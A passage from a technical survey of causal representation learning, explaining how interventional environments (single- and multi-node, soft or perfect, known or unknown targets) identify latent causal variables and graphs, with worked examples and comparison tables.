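The remaining variable, Z₁, is independent of Z₂ in the environment that targets Z₁. In a rival model with the same causal order, W₁ must also be independent of Z₂ in this environment. For each fixed value of Z₂, W₁ is an increasing or a decreasing function of Z₁, because the two models' latent variables determine each other. This function has to turn the distribution of Z₁ into that of W₁, and neither distribution depends on Z₂. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do this, so the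 function can't vary with Z₂, and W₁ depends only on Z₁.

But the learner does not know the causal order. In an alternative model, the target of the other environment might be the cause, or there might be no arrow. That target would then have no parents, so an intervention on Z₂ could not change its distribution. The log ratio between that environment and the observational one would depend only on this target, so its distribution could not change either. The genericity condition excludes such models by requiring that the log ratio's distribution does change under an intervention on Z₂.

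The condition fails only by coincidence. Suppose Z₁ is an angle, Z₂ rotates it, so that Z₁ = Z₂ + e₁ up to full turns, and the intervention on Z₁ makes every angle equally likely. Then Z₁ − Z₂ is independent of Z₂ in all three environments, and each intervention changes only one of these two variables. A model with no arrow fits the data perfectly. (The theorem is about variables on a line rather than a circle, but the example shows the kind of coincidence that the condition rules out.)

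### How many interventions each setting requires

In the table, "fully" means up to order and units, or up to order and a stretching of each axis if neither the mixing nor the latent model has a known form. The counts are per latent variable. Except where the table notes otherwise, they exclude the observational environment, which the learner also needs.

| Source | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions | Count | What the learner recovers |
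|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | perfect | 1 | latent variables fully, graph |
| Varici and colleagues | linear | any with additive noise; others under a condition | perfect | 1 | latent variables fully, graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth, injective | linear Gaussian | perfect | 1 | latent variables fully, graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth, injective | linear Gaussian | soft, not only on the noise | 1 | ancestor relations |
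| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | any | do | 1 | latent variables fully, apart from a shift |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | bounded | soft, with the target's range independent of the others | 1 | latent variables fully, apart from a shift |
| Zhang and colleagues | polynomial | nonlinear | soft | 1 | latent variables up to ancestors; graph if it is a polytree |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth, injective | any with two variables, under genericity | perfect | 1 | latent variables fully, graph |
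| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth, injective | any, under faithfulness | perfect, coupled | 2, no observational data | latent variables fully, graph |
| Varici and colleagues | any smooth, injective | any | perfect, uncoupled | 2 | latent variables fully, graph |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | any smooth, injective | any | soft, coupled | 2, no observational data | graph; latent variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity |

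## Environments that change several latents at once

The results so far assume that each environment changes the mechanism of a single latent variable. Real experiments often violate this assumption. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, point to genetic perturbations, which can have off-target effects, and to robots, where an intervention is likely to affect several causal variables. In such cases the analyst may not know which latent variables changed, or even how many. Some CRISPR screens also deliberately perturb a combination of genes in each environment. Even perturbing one gene can change two latent variables if they represent separate pathways that both include the gene.

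### What the single-target assumption provides

In the linear model, a single-node intervention replaces one of the rank-one terms in the precision matrix of X, so Θₖ − Θ₀ normally has rank 1 if the target has no parents and rank 2 if it does. A multi-node intervention replaces several terms, and the rank can be as high as twice the number of targets. A rank of 2 may then mean one target with parents or two targets without parents.

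In the two-variable example, suppose one environment combines the two earlier interventions, so that Z₂ has variance ¼ and Z₁ is independent noise of variance ¼. The precision matrix of X then has rows (5, 6) and (6, 8). Subtracting Θ₀ leaves a matrix of rank 2 with rows (1.75, 2) and (2, 3). The intervention on Z₁ alone also gave rank 2, so we can't tell from the rank that Z₂ changed too.

The single-target assumption also rules out many false models. For any two full-rank covariance matrices, there is a change of variables that makes both diagonal. So if the data are Gaussian, the observational environment and one other always fit a model with independent latent variables, in which only the variances differ between the two. A learner who knows that each environment has one target can reject this model if more than one variance changes. Without that knowledge, the learner needs further environments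 to reject it.

### Holding several latent variables constant

Multi-node do-interventions are the easiest to analyse, because each target has zero variance no matter how many other targets there are. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) uses this to identify the latent variables when the mixing is linear. The result assumes no parametric form for the latent mechanisms and requires neither known targets nor an observational environment.

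One example has three latent variables, each of which directly causes all the later ones. Each of three environments fixes a different pair of these variables and leaves the third free, so only three of the nine variances (three variables in three environments) are nonzero. After an invertible matrix mixes the latent variables into the observed variables X, all nine variances are nonzero. The learner can therefore look for the linear transformation of X whose coordinates vary in the fewest environments.

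Latent variables can be identified from environments that change several of them at once if the environments are diverse enough. For every pair of latent variables Zᵢ and Zⱼ, one environment must target Zᵢ but not Zⱼ, and another must target Zⱼ but not Zᵢ. Single-node interventions on every latent variable satisfy this condition. It fails if two latent variables are always targeted together, or if one is never targeted without the other.

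The condition is enough to rule out mixtures of latent variables. A candidate variable that mixes Z₁ and Z₂ varies in every environment where at least one of them does, provided that the latent variables left free satisfy no exact linear relation. Some environment fixes Z₁ and leaves Z₂ free, and another does the reverse, so the mixture varies in more environments than either variable. In any invertible transformation, each candidate can be paired with a different latent variable that it contains. If we count the environments in which each variable varies and add up the counts, the total for the candidates is therefore at least the total for the true variables, and the two are equal only if no candidate is a mixture.

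Bing and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by replacing the count with a smooth function that a computer can minimise. They call it a proof of concept and test it on environments that fix all latent variables except one. This case is especially easy because X varies along a single line, whose direction is the free variable's column of the mixing matrix. The analyst could read the columns off the data one at a time.

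### Finding the mixing from shared directions

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, use the same kind of intervention but replace the optimisation with linear algebra. Suppose there are six latent variables and four environments:

| Environment | Latent variables held constant | Latent variables still varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ | Z₄, Z₅, Z₆ |
| 2 | Z₁, Z₄, Z₅ | Z₂, Z₃, Z₆ |
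| 3 | Z₂, Z₄, Z₆ | Z₁, Z₃, Z₅ |
| 4 | Z₃, Z₅, Z₆ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₄ |

In environment 3, X can vary only along the mixing-matrix columns for Z₁, Z₃ and Z₅. The learner can compute the three-dimensional space these columns span, which is the column space of the covariance matrix of X, but can't yet tell the columns apart. Environment 4 gives the space for Z₁, Z₂ and Z₄. The two spaces share one direction, the column for Z₁. Each of the six pairs of environments shares a different direction, so together they give all six columns. Inverting the mixing then gives the latent variables up to permutation and scaling.

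The learner has to find out which environments to combine, because the table's entries are unknown. For any set of environments, the dimension of the shared space equals the number of latent variables that none of them targets. Lee and colleagues prove that these dimensions determine all the targets, up to the numbering of the latent variables, and that an algorithm can find them in polynomial time in d. They assume the same separation condition as Bing and colleagues.

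The method requires interventions that remove all of the targets' variance. If an intervention on Z₂ left even a little variation, X would vary in a fourth direction in environment 3, and the exact covariance matrix would have rank 4 instead of 3. Sensor noise would also raise the rank. Lee and colleagues mention combinatorial CRISPR experiments as an application, but disabling a few genes might not hold constant a latent variable that summarises a whole pathway. A drug that reduces activity by 90 per cent does not meet the requirement.

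### Two noise scales to find the graph

The interventions determine the latent variables, but Lee and colleagues need one more assumption to find the graph. They require observational data at two noise scales, with the same causal coefficients in both. The ratio of the two noise variances must be different for every latent variable. Each scale produces its own dataset, so the two scales are two environments in the sense used here.

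In the two-variable example, suppose the noise variances are both 1 at the first scale, while at the second scale e₁ has variance 4 and e₂ still has variance 1. The learner has already recovered Z₁ and Z₂, and looks for combinations of them that are uncorrelated at both scales. Apart from their units, there is only one such pair:

Z₁ + Z₂, with variance 1 and then 4
Z₂, with variance 1 both times

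These are the noise terms. Since e₁ = Z₁ + Z₂, the learner obtains the equation Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ and the arrow from Z₂ to Z₁. If both noise variances had grown by the same factor, the covariance matrix of the latent variables would only have been scaled by that factor, and infinitely many pairs of linear combinations would have been uncorrelated in both environments.

This change of variables also produced the false model with independent latent variables earlier in the section, where the learner mistook combinations such as noise terms for the latent variables. Here the learner already knows the latent variables and can use the noise terms to work out how they are connected. The calculation uses only covariance matrices and works for Gaussian and non-Gaussian noise. The second noise scale might be hard to obtain, because something has to change the variability of the latent variables without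 altering any causal coefficient.

### Six environments can separate twenty latent variables

For each latent variable, list the environments that target it. The separation condition holds exactly when no variable's list is contained in another's. Mathematicians call such a family of lists an antichain, and Sperner's theorem gives its maximum size. With K environments, it is

K choose K/2

i.e., the number of ways to pick half of the environments (rounding K/2 down if K is odd).

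To prove the bound, we put the K environments in a random order. The probability that a particular list of m environments occupies the first m places is 1/(K choose m), which is at least 1/(K choose K/2). Two lists in an antichain can't both do this in the same order, because one would then contain the other. The probabilities for all the lists therefore add to at most 1, so there are at most K choose K/2 lists. Giving each latent variable a different list of K/2 environments reaches this maximum.

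Four environments can therefore separate 6 latent variables, as in the table above, six can separate 20, and ten can separate 252. In the six-environment design, each environment fixes ten latent variables and leaves ten free, and every set of three environments shares exactly one direction. Learning the graph as well requires additional observational data. For 20 latent variables, the method of Lee and colleagues needs six interventional datasets and two observational ones.

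A simple design uses 2⌈log d⌉ environments for d latent variables, which is 10 for 20 variables if the logarithm is to base 2. Each variable has a binary index, and for each digit, one environment fixes the variables with a 1 in that place and another fixes those with a 0. Bing and colleagues give this number as the minimum, but the antichain argument shows that fewer can suffice. The true minimum also grows with the logarithm of d, and Lee and colleagues point out that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case, even if the latent variables are measured directly and the targets are known.

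This is consistent with the lower bound of d interventions that Squires and colleagues prove, because their bound applies only to single-node interventions, where fewer than d leave some latent variable untargeted. The six-environment design targets each of the 20 latent variables three times. The multi-node designs start to need fewer environments than single-node designs at five latent variables, for which four environments are enough.

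The savings also depend on how well the targets are spread across environments. Lee and colleagues say that the targets need not be carefully designed in advance, since any set that satisfies the separation condition will do. But an unplanned set may not satisfy it. Suppose each of K environments fixes each latent variable with probability ½, independently of the others. For a given ordered pair of variables, the probability that every environment fixing the first also fixes the second, which violates the condition, is (¾)ᴷ. With 20 latent variables there are 380 ordered pairs, so about 32 environments are needed to bring the expected number of violations below 0.05, whereas 20 single-node environments would be enough. With 1,000 latent variables, about 59 random environments meet the same standard, compared with 1,000 single-node environments.

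### Interventions that leave their targets random

Most interventions leave some variation in their targets, so the learner can't look for latent variables with zero variance. Varici and colleagues study this case for linear mixing, allowing latent mechanisms of any smooth form and any number of unknown targets in each environment. Their method combines the environments so that the effects of all targets but one cancel.

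When an environment changes several mechanisms, its log density ratio to the observational environment is the sum of their separate contributions, as the previous section explained. Write Dᵢ for the contribution of an intervention on Zᵢ, and suppose three environments target Z₁ and Z₂, Z₁ and Z₃, and Z₂ and Z₃. Then

(D₁ + D₂) + (D₁ + D₃) − (D₂ + D₃) = 2D₁

The learner has thus computed the effect of intervening on Z₁ alone, although none of the environments came from such an intervention. In practice, Varici and colleagues use scores, which add up in the same way.

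The cancellation requires each latent variable to have the same alternative mechanism in every environment that targets it. If a drug reduced Z₂ by half in one environment and by a third in another, the two D₂ terms would differ, and part of the effect on Z₂ would remain. This is a substantial assumption for off-target effects, whose strength may well vary between perturbations.

The diversity condition also differs from the one for do-interventions. Each environment can be represented by a binary vector of length d, with a 1 for each target. Varici and colleagues require d of these vectors to be linearly independent, which guarantees that for each latent variable, some combination of environments isolates it. Counting the observational environment, the learner therefore needs at least d + 1 environments, as many as with single-node interventions.

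Neither diversity condition implies the other:

| Targets in the interventional environments | Separation condition | Linear independence |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁; Z₂ | holds | holds |
| Z₂; Z₁ and Z₂ | fails, Z₁ is never a target without Z₂ | holds |
| Z₁ and Z₂; Z₂ and Z₃; Z₃ and Z₄; Z₄ and Z₁ | holds | fails |

In the last row, adding the first and third environments and subtracting the second and fourth gives zero, so one of the four provides no new combination.

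The learner does not know the lists, so it can't calculate the right combination in advance. Instead, the algorithm tries whole-number weights until the combined score difference points in only one direction, which happens when the combination isolates a variable without parents. It then removes that direction and repeats the search for the next variable.

The interventions from the two-variable example can illustrate the second row of the table. For linear Gaussian latent variables, the algorithm can use differences between precision matrices. The environment that targets Z₂ alone gives a difference of rank 1, which reveals Z₂. Subtracting this difference from the one for the environment that targets both variables leaves the matrix with rows (−1.25, −1) and (−1, 0), the same difference that the single-node intervention on Z₁ produced earlier.

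In this example, nine times the effect on Z₁ plus four times the effect on Z₂ also has rank 1. A learner who tried this combination would wrongly conclude that 3Z₁ − Z₂ is a latent variable without parents. Varici and colleagues exclude such coincidences with a regularity condition that covers every rational weight. The condition is stricter than necessary here. The example violates it, but for two latent variables the algorithm tries only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so it never tries the misleading combination.

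Under these conditions, soft interventions identify each latent variable up to mixing with its ancestors, and also identify which variables are ancestors of which. Perfect interventions identify the latent variables up to permutation and scaling if the mechanisms have additive noise. The learner removes the remaining mixtures as it does with single-node interventions, and this works even if the environment that changes the target also changes some of its ancestors. Recovering the exact graph also requires a form of faithfulness.

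The search can be slow. With seven latent variables, the theoretical guarantee requires trying whole-number weights from −9 to 9 for each of seven environments, which is about 894 million combinations at each step in the worst case. Varici and colleagues used only weights from −2 to 2 in their simulations with up to eight latent variables, and they say this range is usually enough.

It remains unclear whether fewer than d interventional environments could be enough when the targets stay random. Varici and colleagues argue that the separation condition is not sufficient for such interventions, but their counterexample has two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each, and no observational data. If observational data are added, the theorem of Squires and colleagues shows that the linear model is identifiable. The counterexample therefore does not rule out a logarithmic number of environments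 when observational data are available, and Varici and colleagues leave the necessary conditions open.

### Shifts with no target structure

Sometimes the datasets come from different places or times, without any intervention. Every mechanism may then differ between any two environments, so there may be no observational environment to compare with and no intervention targets to find. Jin and Syrgkanis call these "general environments" and show that, in linear models, such changes can help identify the latent variables.

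Besides linear mixing and linear mechanisms, they assume the same graph in every environment and independent noise terms with different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian. Independent component analysis can then recover the noise terms in each environment, and the learner can match them across environments only because their distributions have different shapes.

For example, let Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ in one environment and Z₁ = ½Z₂ + e₁ in another, and let the variance of Z₂ change as well. With the same mixing as before, the learner recovers these combinations of the measurements, up to scale:

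| Noise term | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1.5X₁ + 2X₂ | 0.5X₂ |
| e₂ | X₁ + X₂ | X₁ + X₂ |

The combination for e₂ is the same in both environments, so Z₂ has no parents and the learner has recovered it. The combination for e₁ changes because it contains both Z₁ and its parent, and from this change the learner can infer the arrow from Z₂ to Z₁. But as with soft interventions, the level of the coefficient remains unknown.

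In general, the combinations for each noise term must change enough across environments to span the same space as the corresponding variable and its parents. As with single-node soft interventions, each variable needs at least one more setting of its coefficients than it has parents. Since no variable can have more than d − 1 parents, d sufficiently diverse environments work for every graph. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these environments identify the graph exactly and the latent variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity, under which a variable may stay mixed with parents that also directly cause all its children.

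Single-node soft interventions can require many more environments for the same result. Suppose there are ten latent variables with an arrow between every pair. The variable without parents needs one setting of its mechanism, the next needs two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. The observational environment provides ten of these settings, one for each mechanism. Each single-node environment adds only one, so the analyst needs 45 more environments. A general environment provides ten new settings at once, so ten environments are enough. With d latent variables, the number of environments needed in the worst case grows in proportion to d if they are general and d² if they are single-node.

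The theorem requires every arrow to be present in every environment. It therefore excludes perfect interventions, which would remove the ambiguity in their targets.

### General environments with nonlinear mixing

In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) obtain the same kind of result for any smooth, invertible mixing function. The environments may change any number of mechanisms, and the learner needs no information about which ones. One version of their theorem assumes that each latent variable is a smooth function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Another allows the noise variance to depend on the parents.

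The proof uses derivatives of the log density of the latent variables. If two latent variables are independent given all the others, the second derivative with respect to both is zero. Kun Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already used this property to find which latent variables are directly related, but it does not determine the direction of every arrow. Ng and colleagues therefore add third derivatives, which can distinguish a variable without children from its parents.

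For instance, let Z₂ = e₂ and Z₁ = Z₂² + e₁, with standard Gaussian noise. Up to a constant, the log density is

−½Z₂² − ½(Z₁ − Z₂²)²

Its second derivative with respect to Z₁ is −1 everywhere, so all further derivatives are zero. The second derivative with respect to Z₂ is −1 + 2Z₁ − 6Z₂², which varies because Z₂ has a child that depends on it nonlinearly. The learner can therefore tell that Z₁ is the variable without children. With more latent variables, the learner finds a childless variable, takes the variables directly related to it as its parents, sets it aside and repeats the search.

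The learner can't compute these derivatives directly, because the latent variables are unknown. But in any rival model that fits the same data, the chain rule implies that each derivative is a weighted sum of the true model's derivatives, plus a term that is the same in every environment. The weights depend only on how the rival's variables relate to the true ones. If a derivative in the rival model is zero in every environment, while the true derivatives change independently of one another, all the weights must be zero. This rules out most mixtures, leaving only the surrounded-node ambiguity.

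For this argument to work, the environments must change all the relevant derivatives in linearly independent ways, at every value of the latent variables. This requires one more environment than there are derivatives that may be nonzero, which means about 50 environments for a chain of ten latent variables and more than 200 if there is an arrow between every pair. The theorem also assumes faithfulness. An analyst can't check from the measurements alone whether the unobserved mechanisms changed in sufficiently different ways.

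Neither theorem on general environments applies to linear Gaussian latent variables, the simplest case. Jin and Syrgkanis need non-Gaussian noise to recover the noise terms, and Ng and colleagues need nonlinear mechanisms because the third derivatives of a Gaussian log density are all zero.

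## What knowing the intervention targets adds

The theorems on general environments do not require the learner to know which mechanisms changed, but they need many environments. Experimenters usually know what they targeted. For example, a biologist knows which gene a perturbation should silence, and an engineer knows which motor received a command. However, knowing a target's name reduces the number of experiments or the assumptions needed only if the name also gives the learner information about the causal graph.

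### Four states of knowledge

Liang and colleagues compare degrees of knowledge about the intervention targets using a standard example, in which clouds affect both a sprinkler and the rain, and the sprinkler and rain both wet the grass. Suppose all four variables are latent and there are five interventional environments, each with one target. Two target the clouds, and the other three target the sprinkler, the rain and the grass, one each. The table gives the number of target assignments that an analyst could not rule out in advance.

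| What the analyst knows | Possible assignments |
|---|---|
| The name of every target | 1 |
| Which environments share a target | 24 |
| Each environment has one target, and every variable is a target at least once | 240 |
| Nothing, except that each environment changes at least one mechanism | 759,375 |

The 24 assignments in the second row are the ways to give four names to four groups of environments, so they differ only in the names. Ng and colleagues state the general proposition that, for single-node interventions, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a permutation of the variables. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, an analyst might know that two datasets share a target if they come from the same experimental setup with different settings, e.g., one drug at two doses.

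The third row has ten times as many assignments because any of the ten pairs of environments could be the pair that shares a target. With only four environments, each with a different target, this uncertainty would disappear, and the analyst would again lack only the names.

In the last row, the analyst can't even assume that the environments cover all the variables. Liang and colleagues prove that the latent variables are then not identifiable in general, however many environments there are, because every intervention might have targeted the same variable. The proof shows that interventions must target each latent variable at least once, but it does not rule out recovery from data in which they do.

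### Linear models reveal their own targets

In the linear model, the algorithm of Squires and colleagues recovers the targets from the data, up to renumbering. In the two-variable example, where Z₂ = e₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁, it finds that environment 1 acts on X₁ + X₂ and environment 2 on X₁ + 2X₂. An analyst who also knew that environment 1 was a drug that suppresses inflammation could call X₁ + X₂ "inflammation", but the estimates would stay the same.

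Knowing the intervention targets can also determine an ordering of the latent variables that the graph leaves open. If Z₂ and Z₃ both cause Z₁ and have no link between them, the learner may number them either way unless their environments are labeled with their targets.

Knowing the intervention targets does not make up for an intervention that is soft or missing. For almost every c, replacing Z₁ with Z₁ + cZ₂ gives a rival model with the same targets and graph as the true model, so an analyst who knew the targets and graph with certainty still could not determine c.

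### Causal Component Analysis: known graph and known targets

Knowing the targets helps more when the mixing function and the latent mechanisms can take any smooth form. Liang and colleagues study this case as Causal Component Analysis, in which the learner knows the causal graph and the target of every environment and has to find the mixing function and the mechanisms. This is easier than causal representation learning, in which the graph is also unknown. Any impossibility result for Causal Component Analysis therefore also applies to causal representation learning, but a positive result may not.

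Their main theorem states that observational data and one perfect intervention per latent variable are enough, provided that each intervention changes its target's mechanism sufficiently. The general theorems for an unknown graph and unknown targets use two interventions per latent variable. Knowing the targets also removes the permutation ambiguity, because each recovered variable is tied to a named target. The only remaining ambiguity is an unknown stretching of each axis.

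The proof compares the true latent variables Z with the variables W of another model that fits the same data and has the same graph and intervention targets. In the chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁, the log density ratio between the environment with an intervention on Z₃ and the observational environment depends only on Z₃ in the true model and only on W₃ in the other. Changing Z₁ or Z₂ does not affect the ratio, so W₃ cannot depend on either of them.

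The log ratio for Z₂ depends on Z₂ and Z₃ in the true model, and on W₂ and W₃ in the rival model. Changing Z₁ affects neither this ratio nor W₃, so it cannot affect W₂. Each rival variable therefore depends only on the corresponding true variable and its ancestors. This part of the argument also works for soft interventions.

A perfect intervention removes the rest of the mixture. In the environment that targets Z₂, both Z₂ and W₂ are independent of Z₃. By the same argument as with two latent variables, W₂ therefore cannot vary with Z₃. This argument also separates Z₁ from its ancestors.

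The proof uses the graph and the targets together. At each step, the learner has to know that the environment's target has the same position in the rival model's graph as in the true graph. If the intervention on Z₂ could correspond to an intervention on the rival model's first cause, the log ratios would no longer match variable by variable.

Knowing the distribution that an intervention produces can also remove the stretching, which knowing the target alone cannot do. Suppose the experimenter knows which joint of a robot arm moved and chose the distribution of its angles. Liang and colleagues show that the learner can then recover the scale of that axis, apart from a possible reversal of direction.

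With only soft interventions, the learner needs more environments to reduce mixing with ancestors. For the chain, Liang and colleagues prove that six sufficiently varied soft interventions on Z₁, plus one on each of the other variables, ensure that the estimate of Z₁ depends on at most Z₁ and Z₂. Far fewer may be enough. Under different conditions, Jin and Syrgkanis show that two coupled soft interventions per latent variable leave the same ambiguity for this chain, even when the graph is unknown.

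### Where an intervention changes too little

Each intervention must again satisfy interventional discrepancy, which requires it to change its target's mechanism sufficiently. With the target's parents held fixed, a small change in the target must almost always change the log ratio. An intervention that does nothing violates this condition, but one that changes the distribution substantially can violate it too.

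Liang and colleagues construct a counterexample from densities with flat tops. For instance, let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent, each with density 1 between 0 and ½ and smooth tails on both sides. Let each intervention extend the flat part of its target's density to the interval from 0 to ¾ and shorten the tails. When both variables lie between 0 and ½, their joint density is 1 in all three environments.

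A disc of radius ¼ fits inside that square. We can rotate each point in the disc around its centre by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls to zero at the edge. This rotation preserves area and the density is constant on the disc, so none of the three distributions changes. But inside the disc, each new coordinate mixes Z₁ and Z₂. This exception is not negligible, because the disc contains about 20 per cent of the observations in every environment.

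Knowing the graph and the targets does not help here, because the rival model has the same graph and targets as the true one. The problem arises only when at least two latent variables have overlapping flat regions, since a rotation has to mix at least two variables. If the variables have no parents, as in this example, an analyst could look for the problem in the data by checking whether both log ratios are constant over a whole region of observations.

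### How few interventions are enough

Liang and colleagues prove that if even one latent variable with a parent lacks an intervention, interventions on the others are not enough to identify the latent variables, even when the learner knows the graph and the targets. In the two-variable example without an intervention on Z₁, the false model that replaces Z₁ with Z₁ + 2Z₂ has the same graph and target as the true model, so knowing both does not rule it out.

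If the learner knows that the latent variables are independent, meaning that the graph has no arrows, d − 1 interventions on different variables are enough, one fewer than in the general case. The last variable is already independent of the others in the observational environment, so it doesn't need a perfect intervention to make it independent. However, d − 2 interventions are not enough, because the learner couldn't distinguish two untargeted Gaussian variables of equal variance from a rotation of them.

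Liang and colleagues prove the result for d − 1 interventions whether or not the targets are known. If the targets are unknown, the learner knows only that each environment has a different one, and recovers the latent variables in an unknown order. This version assumes a slightly stronger form of interventional discrepancy but uses the same number of environments. When the latent variables are independent, knowing the targets therefore adds only the order of the variables.

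### Several named targets in one environment

Liang and colleagues also allow an intervention to act on several named variables at once. In the chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁, suppose one perfect intervention acts on Z₃ and three others act on Z₁ and Z₂ together, each replacing their joint distribution with a different one that does not depend on Z₃. The learner can then recover Z₃ and the pair (Z₁, Z₂), but cannot separate Z₁ from Z₂.

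The number three comes from needing two equations to constrain two variables, W₁ and W₂. Three environments with the same targets give two independent log ratios that depend only on Z₁ and Z₂, so neither ratio changes when Z₃ does. With only one ratio, W₁ and W₂ could both change with Z₃ while leaving that ratio constant. Two ratios that vary in different directions rule this out, so neither W₁ nor W₂ can depend on Z₃.

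In general, a set of n targets needs n + 1 such interventions. If no variable outside the set causes any variable in it, the observational environment can replace one of them, so n interventions are enough. If the latent variables are all independent, 2n sufficiently varied interventions on the same set also separate the variables within it, up to order and stretching.

Known target sets that overlap can also separate variables. If the learner recovers the pairs (Z₁, Z₂) and (Z₂, Z₃), its estimate of Z₂ can depend only on Z₂, the variable they share. But each pair needs two or three environments of its own, so single-node interventions require fewer environments whenever an experimenter can perform them.

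### Separating the value of the targets from the value of the graph

Causal Component Analysis assumes a known graph as well as known targets, so the drop from two interventions per latent variable to one cannot be attributed entirely to the targets. A fair comparison would change only one of these assumptions.

An analyst who knows the graph does not always need to know every intervention target exactly. In the weather example, exchanging the sprinkler and the rain leaves the graph unchanged. Liang and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough if the analyst knows the targets up to such exchanges. The analyst may confuse the sprinkler with the rain but must still distinguish the clouds from the grass. Liang and colleagues leave open the case where the graph has arrows and the analyst knows only which environments share a target.

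A learner who knows which variable each intervention targets may also need only a causal order of those variables, rather than the full graph. Liang and colleagues point out that their theory should still work if the learner assumes arrows that do not exist, so the learner could assume every arrow that the order allows. After recovering the latent variables, the learner could remove each arrow whose source makes no difference to the mechanism of its supposed effect.

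The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues for two latent variables comes closest to showing what knowing the intervention targets adds. They need their genericity condition only to rule out models that swap the roles of the two environments. A learner who knew which environment intervenes on the cause could reject these models without that condition.

The condition requires an intervention on the cause to change the distribution of the effect's log ratio. In the two-variable example, environment 1 reduces the variance of Z₂ to ¼, and environment 2 replaces Z₁ with independent noise of variance ¼. Leaving out constants, their log ratios have these averages:

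| Log ratio | Observational environment | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1: −1.5Z₂² | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| Environment 2: −2Z₁² + ½(Z₁ + Z₂)² | −3.5 | −2 | – |

If intervening on the target of environment 1 changes the average of environment 2's target, but not the reverse, the learner can conclude that the first target is a cause of the second. This does not require knowing the mixing function or the name of either variable.

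Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per latent variable is also enough for larger models, under suitable genericity conditions. They see the main difficulty as the number of ways to misassign the targets, which is d! − 1 for d latent variables, or 3,628,799 for ten. But comparing log ratios may avoid the need to search through these assignments.

Suppose that for every arrow from Zⱼ to Zₖ, the intervention on Zⱼ changes the distribution of the log ratio for Zₖ. In any rival model, that log ratio depends only on the target and its parents, so another intervention can change its distribution only by acting on an ancestor of the target. Every true cause must therefore be an ancestor in the rival model, and any causal order consistent with the rival model is also consistent with the true one. The learner can then assume all the arrows this order allows, and the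 latent variables are identifiable by the theorem of Liang and colleagues.

Neither paper states this combined result, so it warrants more caution than their theorems do. If it is correct, knowing the targets' places in the causal order replaces a genericity condition, not a second round of experiments. An analyst can also examine this condition by estimating the log ratios and their distributions from X.

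Knowing the graph is somewhat useful in itself when the interventions are soft. If an intervention changes only the noise of Z₁, a learner who knows the graph will not conclude that Z₁ has no parents. In a Gaussian model, such an intervention satisfies interventional discrepancy, so the estimate of Z₁ still contains only Z₁ and its ancestors.

### Time series with known targets or recorded actions

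Von Kügelgen and colleagues list time series with known intervention targets as another form of weak supervision. The best-known method of this kind is CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022. It learns from a sequence of observations, such as video frames, and a record of which latent variables were intervened on at each step.

CITRIS assumes that the latent variables at one step depend on those at the previous step but not on each other. They are therefore independent given the previous step and the record of targets, so the problem resembles the case of a graph without arrows. The record shows which mechanisms changed. A step can have several targets as long as the combination varies over time, but the learner cannot separate two variables that are always targeted together. A later version, iCITRIS, also allows effects within a step, but it needs interventions that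 remove those effects.

A latent variable in CITRIS can have several dimensions, such as the position of an object in space. If the interventions only move the object from left to right, they provide no information about how to separate its height from other variables. CITRIS aims to recover only the part of each variable that the interventions affect, called the minimal causal variable. Interventions labelled "position" may therefore identify only part of the object's position.

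The same group's BISCUIT method (2023) does not need a record of targets. The learner observes an action, such as the movement of a robot's arm, but not which objects it affects. The method assumes that each latent variable has two mechanisms, one for when the action interacts with it and one for when it does not. An unobserved binary variable, which depends on the action and the previous state, determines which mechanism applies. Different latent variables must have different patterns of interaction over time.

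BISCUIT thus makes an assumption about how mechanisms switch instead of requiring named targets. This is plausible for a robot that either touches an object or does not, but less so for a drug whose effect grows steadily with the dose. These methods also need repeated observations of the same system, which ordinary single-cell sequencing does not provide.

### When the labels are wrong

A valid single-node intervention can still have the wrong label. Suppose a drug thought to suppress inflammation actually slows cell division. The learner recovers cell division correctly, but the analyst calls it inflammation. The analyst cannot detect this mistake from any dataset of X alone, because X does not depend on the names given to the latent variables.

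If the label also places the target in a known graph, the analyst can often test the label. If environment 2 in the two-variable example acted on the cause, its log ratio would have the same distribution in environment 1 as in the observational environment. But the average rises from −3.5 to −2, so that label must be wrong. No such test would detect a swap of the sprinkler and rain labels, because the two variables have equivalent positions in the graph.

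An off-target effect is harder to assess because its consequences depend on which other variable is affected. Suppose environment 2, labeled as an intervention on Z₁, also reduces the variance of Z₂ to ¼. The linear algorithm still recovers Z₁ correctly, because it has already found the direction of Z₂ from environment 1 and removes it. The analyst can also detect the off-target effect, because the coefficient of the Z₂ direction is 1 in the observational precision matrix but 4 in environment 2, and the two would be equal if the mechanism of Z₂ had not changed.

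An off-target effect on a descendant can do more damage. Suppose environment 1, labelled Z₂, reduces the variance of Z₂ to ¼ but also weakens the dependence of Z₁ on Z₂ from −1 to −½. The difference between its precision matrix and the observational one has rows (1.75, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.25), and its determinant is −0.0625. A single-node intervention on a variable without parents would give a determinant of zero, so an analyst with exact data would notice that this is not such an intervention.

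With finite samples, the analyst could easily miss a discrepancy this small. In their experiments, Squires and colleagues treat a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total, and this matrix meets that threshold. The algorithm would then take the matrix's main direction as the cause and return roughly Z₂ − 0.27Z₁ instead of Z₂. This variable has a correlation of 0.98 with Z₂ in the observational environment, but it contains part of its supposed effect.

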